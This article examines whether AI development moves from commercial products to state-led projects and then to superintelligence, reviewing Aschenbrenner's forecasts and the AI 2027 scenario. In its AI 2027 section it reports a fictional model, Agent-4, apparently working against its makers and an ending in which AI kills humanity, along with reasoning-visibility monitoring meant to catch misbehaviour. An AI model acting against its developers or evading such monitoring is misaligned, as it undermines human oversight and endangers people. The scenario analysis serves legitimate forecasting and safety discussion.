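# Does AI development proceed in stages from commercial products to superintelligence?

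## What does it mean to say that AI develops in stages?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or recognising what is in a photograph. The general-purpose systems that now dominate the field are recent. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. A little over three years later, roughly one in ten people worldwide used large AI models, according to *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI. A few companies build the strongest models and sell access to them.

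Some forecasters think the sale of AI products is the first stage of a longer sequence. Governments then invest because they come to see AI as a matter of national security, and superintelligence follows, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On this view, a stage is a period in which one kind of actor, funding or capability dominates, rather than a point on a smooth trend. In the commercial stage, private capital and product sales pay for the most advanced AI and set its direction. In the national security stage, a state becomes a leading funder or director of that AI for security reasons.

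### What changes when the stage changes

The sequence changes criteria partway through. "Commercial" and "national security" describe who pays for AI and why, while "superintelligence" describes what AI can do, whoever owns it. "Stage" can therefore refer to capability, to money and control, or to use, and people who disagree about whether AI has entered a new stage may mean different things by the word.

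In popular usage, the stages are levels of capability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* lists the usual three: narrow AI, which does single tasks, then AI that equals humans, then superintelligence. These levels don't depend on whether a ministry, a start-up or a university built the system. They also fit current systems badly. Business Today classes today's AI as narrow, but Pruet and colleagues point out that a single model can now hold a conversation, write software and solve some advanced problems in mathematics.

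Capability, money and use can also change at different times. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump credited private industry with the American lead in AI but also raised "new national security considerations". According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order calls for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to test new models against a secret benchmark. Companies had paid for those models and meant them for paying customers. The models had become capable enough to involve an intelligence agency, and officials were worried about more uses, but companies were still paying for training.

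### Order, separateness and dependence

Three tests make the sequence something that evidence can support or undermine.

In the simplest sense, AI develops in stages if one stage comes before the next. Evidence for this would be private investment and product sales at scale some years before any state became a leading funder, and a state in that role before any system surpassed people in all areas. A government that directed the work from the start would count against it, and so would a company that reached superintelligence while the government was still only a customer. A single defence contract wouldn't settle the question, because a ministry can buy a few licences without paying for or directing the development of the models.

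Stages are separate if there is a visible break between them, and the technical record is little help in finding one. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest of 2010, an average increase of four to five times a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise describes investment in AI training as doubling every year for nearly a decade. Steady growth has no natural breaks, so any dates chosen to divide it into stages would be arbitrary. A break, if there is one, should appear in who funds and controls AI development. For example, the government's share of frontier spending might climb from minor to leading within a few years, or a law might move decisions from company boards to officials. If public and private money rise together and officials and executives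 share control throughout, the stages are not separate.

It is much harder to establish whether the later stage needs the earlier one, because that depends on what would have happened without the earlier stage. Dependence is more plausible if product revenue paid for the data centres that a state later used, or if the last step towards superintelligence costs more than private firms can raise. A state that could build superintelligence without an existing commercial AI industry would be evidence against it. The usual comparison, the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, fits the staged account poorly on this point. The US government paid for it from the beginning, at a cost that Hendrycks and colleagues put at 0.4% of US GDP, and no commercial nuclear industry came first.

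A technology can pass one test and fail another. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. In their account, it began as an aid to commercial navigation and later transformed naval warfare, so that nations once safe from European navies no longer were. The example passes the tests of order and dependence, because commercial use came first and the navies relied on an instrument developed for commerce. It fails the test of separateness, because merchant ships kept using chronometers after navies adopted them. AI could follow the same pattern, with security work added to a commercial business that continues alongside it.

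### Description, forecast and advice

Writers on this subject tend to mix three kinds of claim: what has happened, what will happen, and what governments ought to do. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, makes all three. It says that several "AI Manhattan Projects", with money from some of the world's most powerful corporations, are already under way. It forecasts that a nation in sole possession of superintelligence might overpower others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. It also urges states to deter rivals' projects by threatening sabotage, to keep AI chips away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

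Some of their sentences serve more than one purpose. For example, "Superintelligence is inescapably a matter of national security" is phrased as a description, but it depends on a forecast about a technology that does not yet exist, and it prepares the reader for the advice.

The distinction matters because each kind of claim is tested by different evidence. Records of spending and contracts can confirm or refute a description. Until events show whether a forecast was right, it can be judged only by its trends and proposed mechanism. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted that the US government would end up running a project to build superintelligence, is mainly a forecast. Advice can be bad even when the forecast behind it is good. It can also change the outcome being forecast, since a government that reads that its rivals are bound to race may start racing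 itself. Pruet and colleagues chose not to predict timelines or end-states, and none of the senior national security figures they interviewed claimed to be able to predict how things would go.

### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary by author. Forecasters often treat AGI as the start of a new stage, so the stricter their definition, the later they expect that stage to begin.

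*Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It is the supposed end of the sequence, but definitions of it differ. A bill before the US House of Representatives would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* defines it more strictly, as superiority in every conceivable task. A system could surpass humans in most fields years before it did so in every task, and the bill's clause about disempowerment could cover a dangerous system that lacked broad abilities.

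An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in capability caused by AI improving AI. If one happened inside a company, it could take AI from commercial products to superintelligence with no government stage in between, so the idea bears on both the order of the stages and their dependence on one another.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The staged claim concerns only these models. Much military AI falls outside the term, including the image recognition and late-phase targeting that Pruet and colleagues set aside, so a state can spend heavily on military AI without paying for a frontier model. The boundary moves every year, and lawmakers and officials have tried to define it in different ways, including the NSA's benchmark and the House bill's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which an official would adjust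 annually.

The number of those operations used to train a model is its *training compute*. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic calculation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute has tracked both the cost of models and their ability, so it allows comparison between companies, countries and years. It is a less complete measure than it used to be, because since autumn 2024 developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer, which happens after training.

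*Capital expenditure* (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips, and it shows who is paying for the physical build-out. A *run rate* is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company's monthly sales climb in even steps from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, its run rate at the end of the year is $24 billion, but its revenue for the year is only $18 billion. AI companies often report the run rate, so the difference matters when judging whether customers have covered the cost of the data centres.

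### "Super Intelligence" as an official word

Since September 2026 the US government has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. Trump proposed the change in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, arguing that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

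Trump's order uses "Super Intelligence" in two senses, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. In the opening section, Trump declares that the capabilities of frontier systems increasingly amount to "a new era of Super Intelligence", which sounds like an announcement that the last stage has begun. Section 3, which governs how agencies apply the order, gives the term the US Code's existing definition of "artificial intelligence": a machine-based system that can, for objectives humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Spam filters and software that suggests driving routes both meet that definition.

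The new name has little legal force so far. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It did give the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new federal definition, but only Congress could put that definition into statute. On 6 December, Giella still defined the official term with the old statutory wording in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). She also reported that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", while half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

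Spelling is a rough guide to which meaning is intended. Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" for the hypothetical technology, while the administration writes "Super Intelligence" for the whole field. In October, Carter (2026) reported the creation of a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Neither the Force's name nor an official boast about American leadership in SI is evidence that the third stage has begun. That evidence would have to come from what the systems can do. In a report on the order, a Tom's Hardware journalist judged that the latest models were nowhere near superintelligence as experts describe it, though this assessment was not based on a test.

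### The positions

Some writers hold that the stages are real and come one after another, with each preparing the next. Others think they overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, describe corporate "Manhattan Projects" in which private firms are already funding the pursuit of superintelligence, the goal that the strict sequence puts last. A third group regards AI as an ordinary technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, without leading to superintelligence. Still others think governments can choose not to allow superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar started from this premise when they introduced bills in September 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither bill had become law when The Standard reported on them in November.

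## How does Aschenbrenner's account lead from chatbots to a government project?

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the staged view its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Fortune (2025) compared his purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert American elites to the Soviet threat.

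Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that sales of AI products will justify larger clusters of chips, which, together with better algorithms and better ways of using a model, will produce AGI by about 2027. Copies of that AGI would then do AI research, speeding up progress until AI systems far surpass people. He expects the US government to step in shortly before this acceleration because officials will see it coming.

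### From sales to agents

The first step in Aschenbrenner's account is revenue growth. He expected AI revenue to double every six months, from a run rate of about $2 billion in February 2024 to about $10 billion by early 2025, $20–40 billion by the end of 2025 and $100 billion by mid-2026. The last figure is higher than his own trend implies, since four or five doublings from $2 billion give only $32–64 billion.

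Revenue on that scale has to convince boards and lenders that more computing will sell, but it doesn't have to cover the whole cost of the next data centre. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his expectation that the big technology companies would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, and that one of them would probably sell bonds on the same scale.

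Much of the money buys clusters, large groups of chips that work together to train a single model. Aschenbrenner projected that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 top-end chips drawing 100 megawatts in 2024 to a million chips drawing one gigawatt in 2026. At that rate, it would draw 100 gigawatts in 2030, the power he gives for a "trillion-dollar cluster". He expected total investment in AI computing to grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year.

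More computing power and better algorithms make a model more capable. "Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for removing limits that keep people from using much of that capability. A simple chatbot answers in one go, with no tools and little memory of the task. If developers let the same model reason step by step, run programs, browse the web and work on a task for days, it can do far more. The result is an agent, software that carries out tasks rather than answering questions about them. Aschenbrenner expected agents to become "drop-in remote workers", which a firm could use much as it would a new employee with a laptop.

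### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures all this in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. OOMs are convenient because they add when the underlying factors multiply.

Aschenbrenner estimates that computing grows by about half an OOM a year, so the largest training run uses about 3.2 times as many calculations as the largest run of the year before. This is slightly cautious, since Pruet and colleagues report historical growth of fourfold to fivefold a year, or 0.6–0.7 OOMs. He adds another half an OOM a year for better algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with 3.2 times fewer calculations, the effect is the same as having 3.2 times more chips, so he counts it as growth in "effective compute". He also adds roughly half an OOM a year for unhobbling, because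 a model with good tools performs like a larger model without them.

The three rates of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to 1.5 OOMs a year, or a factor of about 32. The table applies this combined rate to the 4.75 years from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2027.

| Drivers counted | OOMs a year | OOMs by end of 2027 | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.5 | 2.4 | about 240 |
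| Computing and algorithms | 1.0 | 4.75 | about 56,000 |
| Computing, algorithms and unhobbling | 1.5 | 7.1 | about 13 million |

The estimates for computing and algorithms are firmer because researchers can measure both and extend the trends. The estimate for unhobbling has wide error bars because nobody can say how much extra computing power would match the gain from giving a model a web browser.

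Aschenbrenner gets from the sum to AGI by looking at the previous leap. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school student. Another leap of that size would arrive around 2027 and produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher. Accepting this, he writes, only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph".

The trend lines measure the inputs to a model, but the conclusion is about its abilities. Effective compute could grow tenfold a year and the model could still lack some ability that research depends on. This is the weakest step in the technical half of the argument. In a critique for Lawfare two months after the essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) objected that its claims of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

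### A decade of research in a year

AGI matters so much in this account because developers can copy it. Once one model can do an AI researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million of them working on better AI. With human researchers, algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of their work gives five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He expects the automated researchers to make the same progress in a year or less.

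Aschenbrenner acknowledges bottlenecks, including the number of chips available for experiments, which does not grow just because more researchers want to use them. But even a much weaker speed-up would leave governments little time to respond, and the political half of his forecast depends on that short timeline.

### How Washington wakes up

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a series of shocks, rather than one decisive event, to draw the government into AI development. In his scenario, AI earns large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, and some companies become worth $10 trillion. The first frightening demonstrations follow, perhaps of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Scientists, executives and officials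 gradually agree that AGI is close, and people in Washington begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AI. The discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading AI companies could hasten the change.

| When | Companies and technology | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI revenue passes $100 billion a year; models beat PhDs at raw problem-solving | Interest grows |
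| 2026/27 | Consensus forms that AGI is close | Mood in Washington turns sombre |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | Training on clusters costing over $100 billion; agents start to automate software engineering and other office work | "The Project" gets under way |
| 2028/29 | Intelligence explosion | The Project runs the work |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence | Military uses stay with the state |

Aschenbrenner models the government's sudden turn to AI on its response to Covid in the spring of 2020. In late February, he recalls, few people took the virus seriously, and the mayor of New York was still encouraging residents to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP. Few officials acted on the exponential growth in infections until the threat was close, and then they acted on an enormous scale. Aschenbrenner expects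 a similarly late, crude and dramatic response to AI.

The comparison makes an abrupt change of policy believable. It is less useful for predicting which policy the government will choose, because neither measure Aschenbrenner cites, a shutdown or emergency spending, resembles a programme to build something before a rival does.

The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent, and it began slowly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in a 1939 letter. The committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his experiments, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. If officials took as long to act after a consensus in 2026/27, The Project would start in 2028 or 2029, when Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion.

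### What The Project would be

In Aschenbrenner's account, once the government project is under way, a few hundred researchers move to a secure site and the United States builds a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. The leading AI companies merge, Congress pays for chips and power, and democratic allies join a coalition.

Aschenbrenner writes that the government project need not be literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, although it might be. He expects something more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government would form a joint venture through defence contracts or a similar arrangement. The companies would agree to it "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), as they agreed to the safety commitments the White House sought in 2023. In a footnote he points out that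 private firms may make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his Project would be unusually private by comparison.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reads the proposal as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That conveys the scale but is unclear about ownership. Aschenbrenner describes something closer to "soft" nationalisation, in which a state controls companies through contracts, orders and oversight without owning them. A forecast of soft nationalisation is harder to test. A merged national laboratory would be easy to recognise, but officials and executives could argue for years about whether extensive contracts and security rules amounted to The Project.

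### A forecast that doubles as advice

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", though the chapter also gives plenty of advice. He thinks an earlier start would be better, calls The Project the only sane option and suggests the Senate should confirm its senior officials.

Aschenbrenner wants a government project mainly because he thinks private companies cannot protect superintelligence from spies, keep it under a legitimate chain of command or manage its dangers. He predicts one because he is sure that officials will come to agree. If they find his reasons weak, or decide that regulation and a few contracts are enough, his political forecast will fail even if all his technical forecasts come true.

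Governments have often bought important technologies from private firms without nationalising them. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of electricity. Every tank and missile factory needs it, yet private inventors and firms developed and spread it, and the state buys it like everyone else. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. The reply argues that large-scale nationalisation is expensive, and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without it.

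Aschenbrenner argues that AGI will look more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. Whether he is right depends on how sudden and how one-sided the military gain would be. A state has little reason to take charge of its AI suppliers if AI strengthens every army gradually, but a strong reason if a short lead would let one country disarm another. In an earlier chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he illustrates the second case with the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. That estimate depends on the intelligence explosion, because only a very fast speed-up in research could fit decades of military progress into so short a time. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace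 can accept the whole commercial part of his account and still doubt The Project.

### Why the second and third stages are joined

In Aschenbrenner's account, the government gets involved before superintelligence exists, largely because officials expect it. In the essay's opening, which The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?* quotes, he predicts that national security forces will be unleashed "along the way" to machines smarter than people.

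Judged by the three tests, Aschenbrenner's account has a clear order, with companies leading first, then the state, and superintelligence coming last. The commercial stage is also fairly separate from what follows, because control of the work passes from companies to the state within a year or two. The national security stage is not separate from superintelligence in the same way, because the purpose of The Project is to build superintelligence. He describes no intermediate period in which the state pays for frontier AI to meet ordinary military needs and only later pursues superintelligence.

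In Aschenbrenner's account, the government project depends on the commercial stage for both its technology and the warning that prompts the state to act. He expects soaring AI revenue, $10 trillion valuations and trillion-dollar clusters to alert both Washington and Beijing. Superintelligence depends on the state in a weaker sense. Aschenbrenner never claims that a private company would be technically unable to build it, and he remarks that the federal government would step in if a lab did so tomorrow. He expects the government to contribute money for the largest clusters, protection from theft and someone accountable in charge.

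He also leaves the timing open. Officials might grasp the situation a couple of years ahead, or only in the middle of the intelligence explosion. In the second case, the commercial stage would last almost until superintelligence, and the state would take over after the explosion had begun.

Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the first dangerous years are over, just as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. His full sequence is therefore commercial products, a government project that produces superintelligence, and then commercial products again.

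### How the forecast has held up

A year after the essay came out, one reader checked its figures against public data through June 2025 and concluded that they mostly held. Investment, chip production and electricity were on track. The four largest American spenders planned about $320 billion of capital expenditure for 2025, while Aschenbrenner's trend implied roughly $300 billion of total AI investment by the middle of that year.

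The largest single cluster was behind his trend, which implied about 300,000 top-end chips working on one training run by mid-2025. The largest runs the auditor could verify used 100,000 to 150,000. Revenue lagged too. Microsoft had reached his early-2025 milestone, with an AI run rate of $13 billion that January, but OpenAI did not reach $10 billion until June, and the next milestone was months away.

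"On track" was generous in places. The electricity estimate, 2.3–2.9% of US consumption against a forecast of 3%, counted capacity that companies had contracted for but not yet connected. The spending totals included projects unrelated to AI. The auditor estimated that AI chips took 6–7% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of them, while the forecast implied a share in the mid-teens. The drivers were even harder to estimate. The auditor put gains from algorithms at 0.2 to 0.8 OOMs a year and gains from unhobbling at 0.2 to 0.9, ranges that include Aschenbrenner's half OOM but also much smaller and larger gains.

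Later checks have been more favourable to the commercial part of the chain. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile in which Stephen Witt credits the essay with four correct predictions: AI infrastructure spending that rivals the US defence budget, Chinese espionage against AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms PhDs at intellectual tasks. Revenue has also picked up. By October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a revenue run rate of about $81 billion by itself. Witt's list does not include The Project, but Aschenbrenner expected it between late 2026 and 2028, so that forecast is not yet overdue.

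Aschenbrenner has also bet money on his thesis. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed about $45 billion at its peak, according to Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*. In July 2026 its leveraged bets on AI stocks collapsed. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, as Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*. Neither return is much evidence about whether AGI is near, because share prices can fall, and a leveraged fund can nearly fail, while the technology keeps improving. But the fund gives him a financial interest in the argument. Anthropic is one of its largest holdings, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, as Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* notes.

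In a letter to investors of 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner moved his date for superintelligence up to 2028, two years before the latest date in his essay, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a summary for the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech, gives his estimate that overall progress already runs at 1.5 to 2 times its former pace. He models 2027 as bringing two to six years of progress, with a median of about three. That is well short of a decade of progress in one year, so the new date comes from an earlier start, not a faster intelligence explosion.

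The earlier date makes his sequence harder to complete in time. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a government that wants to build it has about a year to merge the companies, secure the sites and put up the clusters. Otherwise it would have to take over late, which he had warned would be chaotic.

In the letter, Aschenbrenner also considers that the government might stop AI development through regulation. He gives a 10% chance to a total government shutdown of AI after a catastrophe, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a repost of a hostile article from the financial blog ZeroHedge. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* quotes him making superintelligence by 2028 conditional on there being no regulatory ban. Shutdowns were half of the government's response to Covid in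 2020, so his comparison to Covid supports this outcome at least as well as it supports The Project.

A Hindustan Times commentator sees a different path to state control, through economic power. Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion even under heavy restrictions. The commentator argues that any firm so dominant "would surely end up dominated by the state". The state would then have reason to act whether or not superintelligence was close.

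## How do other scenarios order the same steps?

Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge before superintelligence, mainly to build it. Other forecasters start from the same companies and similar trends but give the state a later or smaller role. One detailed alternative is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In this scenario, a private company automates its own research, and the US government spends 2027 reacting to what the company has built.

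### A company in the lead

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's team started at the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. They drew on trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. They call the result one of many possible futures and say they were trying to predict, not to recommend. The causal links between events therefore matter more than the exact months.

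Two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, stand in for the American leader and its main Chinese rival. In mid-2025 the first AI agents go on sale as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but they often bungle the job. Coding agents do better. The rest of the story follows from OpenBrain's decision to build models that are especially good at AI research. Its managers choose this because the more of that work they automate, the faster they can move against both China and their American competitors.

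Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a progress multiplier to track how much AI speeds up a company's work on its algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The measure leaves out gains from buying more chips.

| When | Inside OpenBrain | Multiplier | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates much routine coding | 1.5 | Little |
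| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 keeps improving | | China nationalises its AI research |
| Late 2026 | A cheaper Agent-1 goes on sale | | US Defense Department signs its first contracts |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 trains continuously and stays in-house | 3 | China steals Agent-2; the White House adds its own people to OpenBrain's security team |
| March–May 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best humans | 4 | The president's advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent; OpenBrain's staff need security clearances |
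| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 outdoes human AI researchers | 50 | After a leak, officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence, if the race continues | | Officials and executives share oversight |

When AI makes algorithmic research 50 times faster, a year of ordinary progress takes about a week. The speedup is much smaller earlier, when OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Together they do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster because experiments still need chips and writing code faster brings diminishing returns.

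The American government gets involved in small steps, each a response to something that has already happened. When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, a few of them raise nationalisation. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would ruin a successful company, so he only adds security requirements to its defence contract. After Chinese spies steal the model, he sends in military and intelligence personnel. By May his advisers have seen an early Agent-3 and expect AGI soon, but they concentrate on security and clearances. The joint committee is not formed until October, after a newspaper publishes a leaked memo suggesting that Agent-4 may be working against its makers.

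China takes the steps in a different order. In mid-2026, its leader requires the country's AI companies to pool their research, when they are about six months behind OpenBrain and hold about 12% of the world's AI computing power. He intervenes because chips are scarce and scattered companies would waste the few they have. So within one scenario, the state takes over before AI research is automated in China and while it is being automated in the United States.

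The oversight committee must then choose whether to keep racing, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, and once enough robots exist, the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources. Outside researchers join the safety work, and developers switch to a design that keeps the model's written reasoning visible so they can catch it misbehaving. Superintelligence arrives in 2028 and obeys senior company and government officials.

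The slowdown ending comes closest to Aschenbrenner's Project, since the leading efforts also merge. But the merger happens after AI has begun to do most of the research, and it is a response to evidence that a model is untrustworthy.

The late American response depends partly on secrecy. By May 2027, OpenBrain has been using Agent-2 for months without releasing it, so few people outside the company and a small circle of officials know how fast it is moving. A reader who commented on a later post by the team doubted this, guessing that customers now get the best coding agents only about a month after the developers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview took longer. The company began using it internally on 24 February 2026 and released it six weeks later, on 7 April, which is still a much shorter delay than OpenBrain's. If real companies keep releasing models this quickly, officials will have less excuse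 for being surprised, and the state could step in earlier than it does in the scenario.

### How reality has compared

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's group checked its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). Progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that assistants would be unreliable and that coding tools would catch on.

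OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company reached that value in June. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the team expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

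Two other measures are harder to interpret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of coding task that a model can finish 80% of the time. That length grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the team's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph they first published, which contained an error. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest single training run. The team's best guess was that no company had trained a model with far more computing power than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but companies disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed.

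The research speed-up scored worst, at 17%. The team now thinks AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their estimate for the end of that year is close to the one they originally gave for the beginning. In a reply published on Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that the low score mostly reflects this correction rather than slow growth since. He also wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading. The correction still matters for the sequence because the speed-up drives every step in the scenario from Agent-1 to superintelligence.

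The 65% also depends on how the team combines the scores. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the team preferred to average by category, which gave 58–66%. The team scored its own predictions, although it published the reasoning behind each score.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. Kokotajlo himself uses 75%. The team called the early-2026 prediction of coding automation "very on-point" and said its biggest miss was public concern, because the survey it had chosen to track showed no rise. It also judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security, which in the scenario is too weak to keep Chinese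 spies out.

The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. The team found no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects or made a priority of acquiring chips for them. They admitted that they were not China experts but thought they would probably have heard if it had. Other details about China were closer. The 12% share of computing power still seemed reasonable to them, and Chinese models were a few months behind. Two copies of the update differ on the size of that gap. The blog version puts it at seven months, while *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four.

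The scenario's commercial and technical predictions have therefore held up better than the one large state intervention it predicted by mid-2026. This is a small sample, and Beijing could still act. The most important American steps are set for 2027, and would come later if events moved at three-quarters of the scenario's pace.

### When the takeoff might come

Forecasters often call the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence the "takeoff". In the original scenario, it takes place in 2027. At 65% of that scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The February grading also allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and placed it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

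The team's forecasts start from a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he and two colleagues had a simpler way to estimate the date, which starts from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, a factor they call the uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate.

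Kokotajlo's middle estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the Automated Coder, with the uplift's excess over 1 doubling every five months. That excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would arrive in late 2027. The inputs are partly judgements, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

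The team also estimates the date from revenue. They found that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many AI tests, and they guess what revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. They also use METR's measurements of task length. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. However, the same people chose the parameters, which weakens this evidence, and they acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, thought the combined model too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

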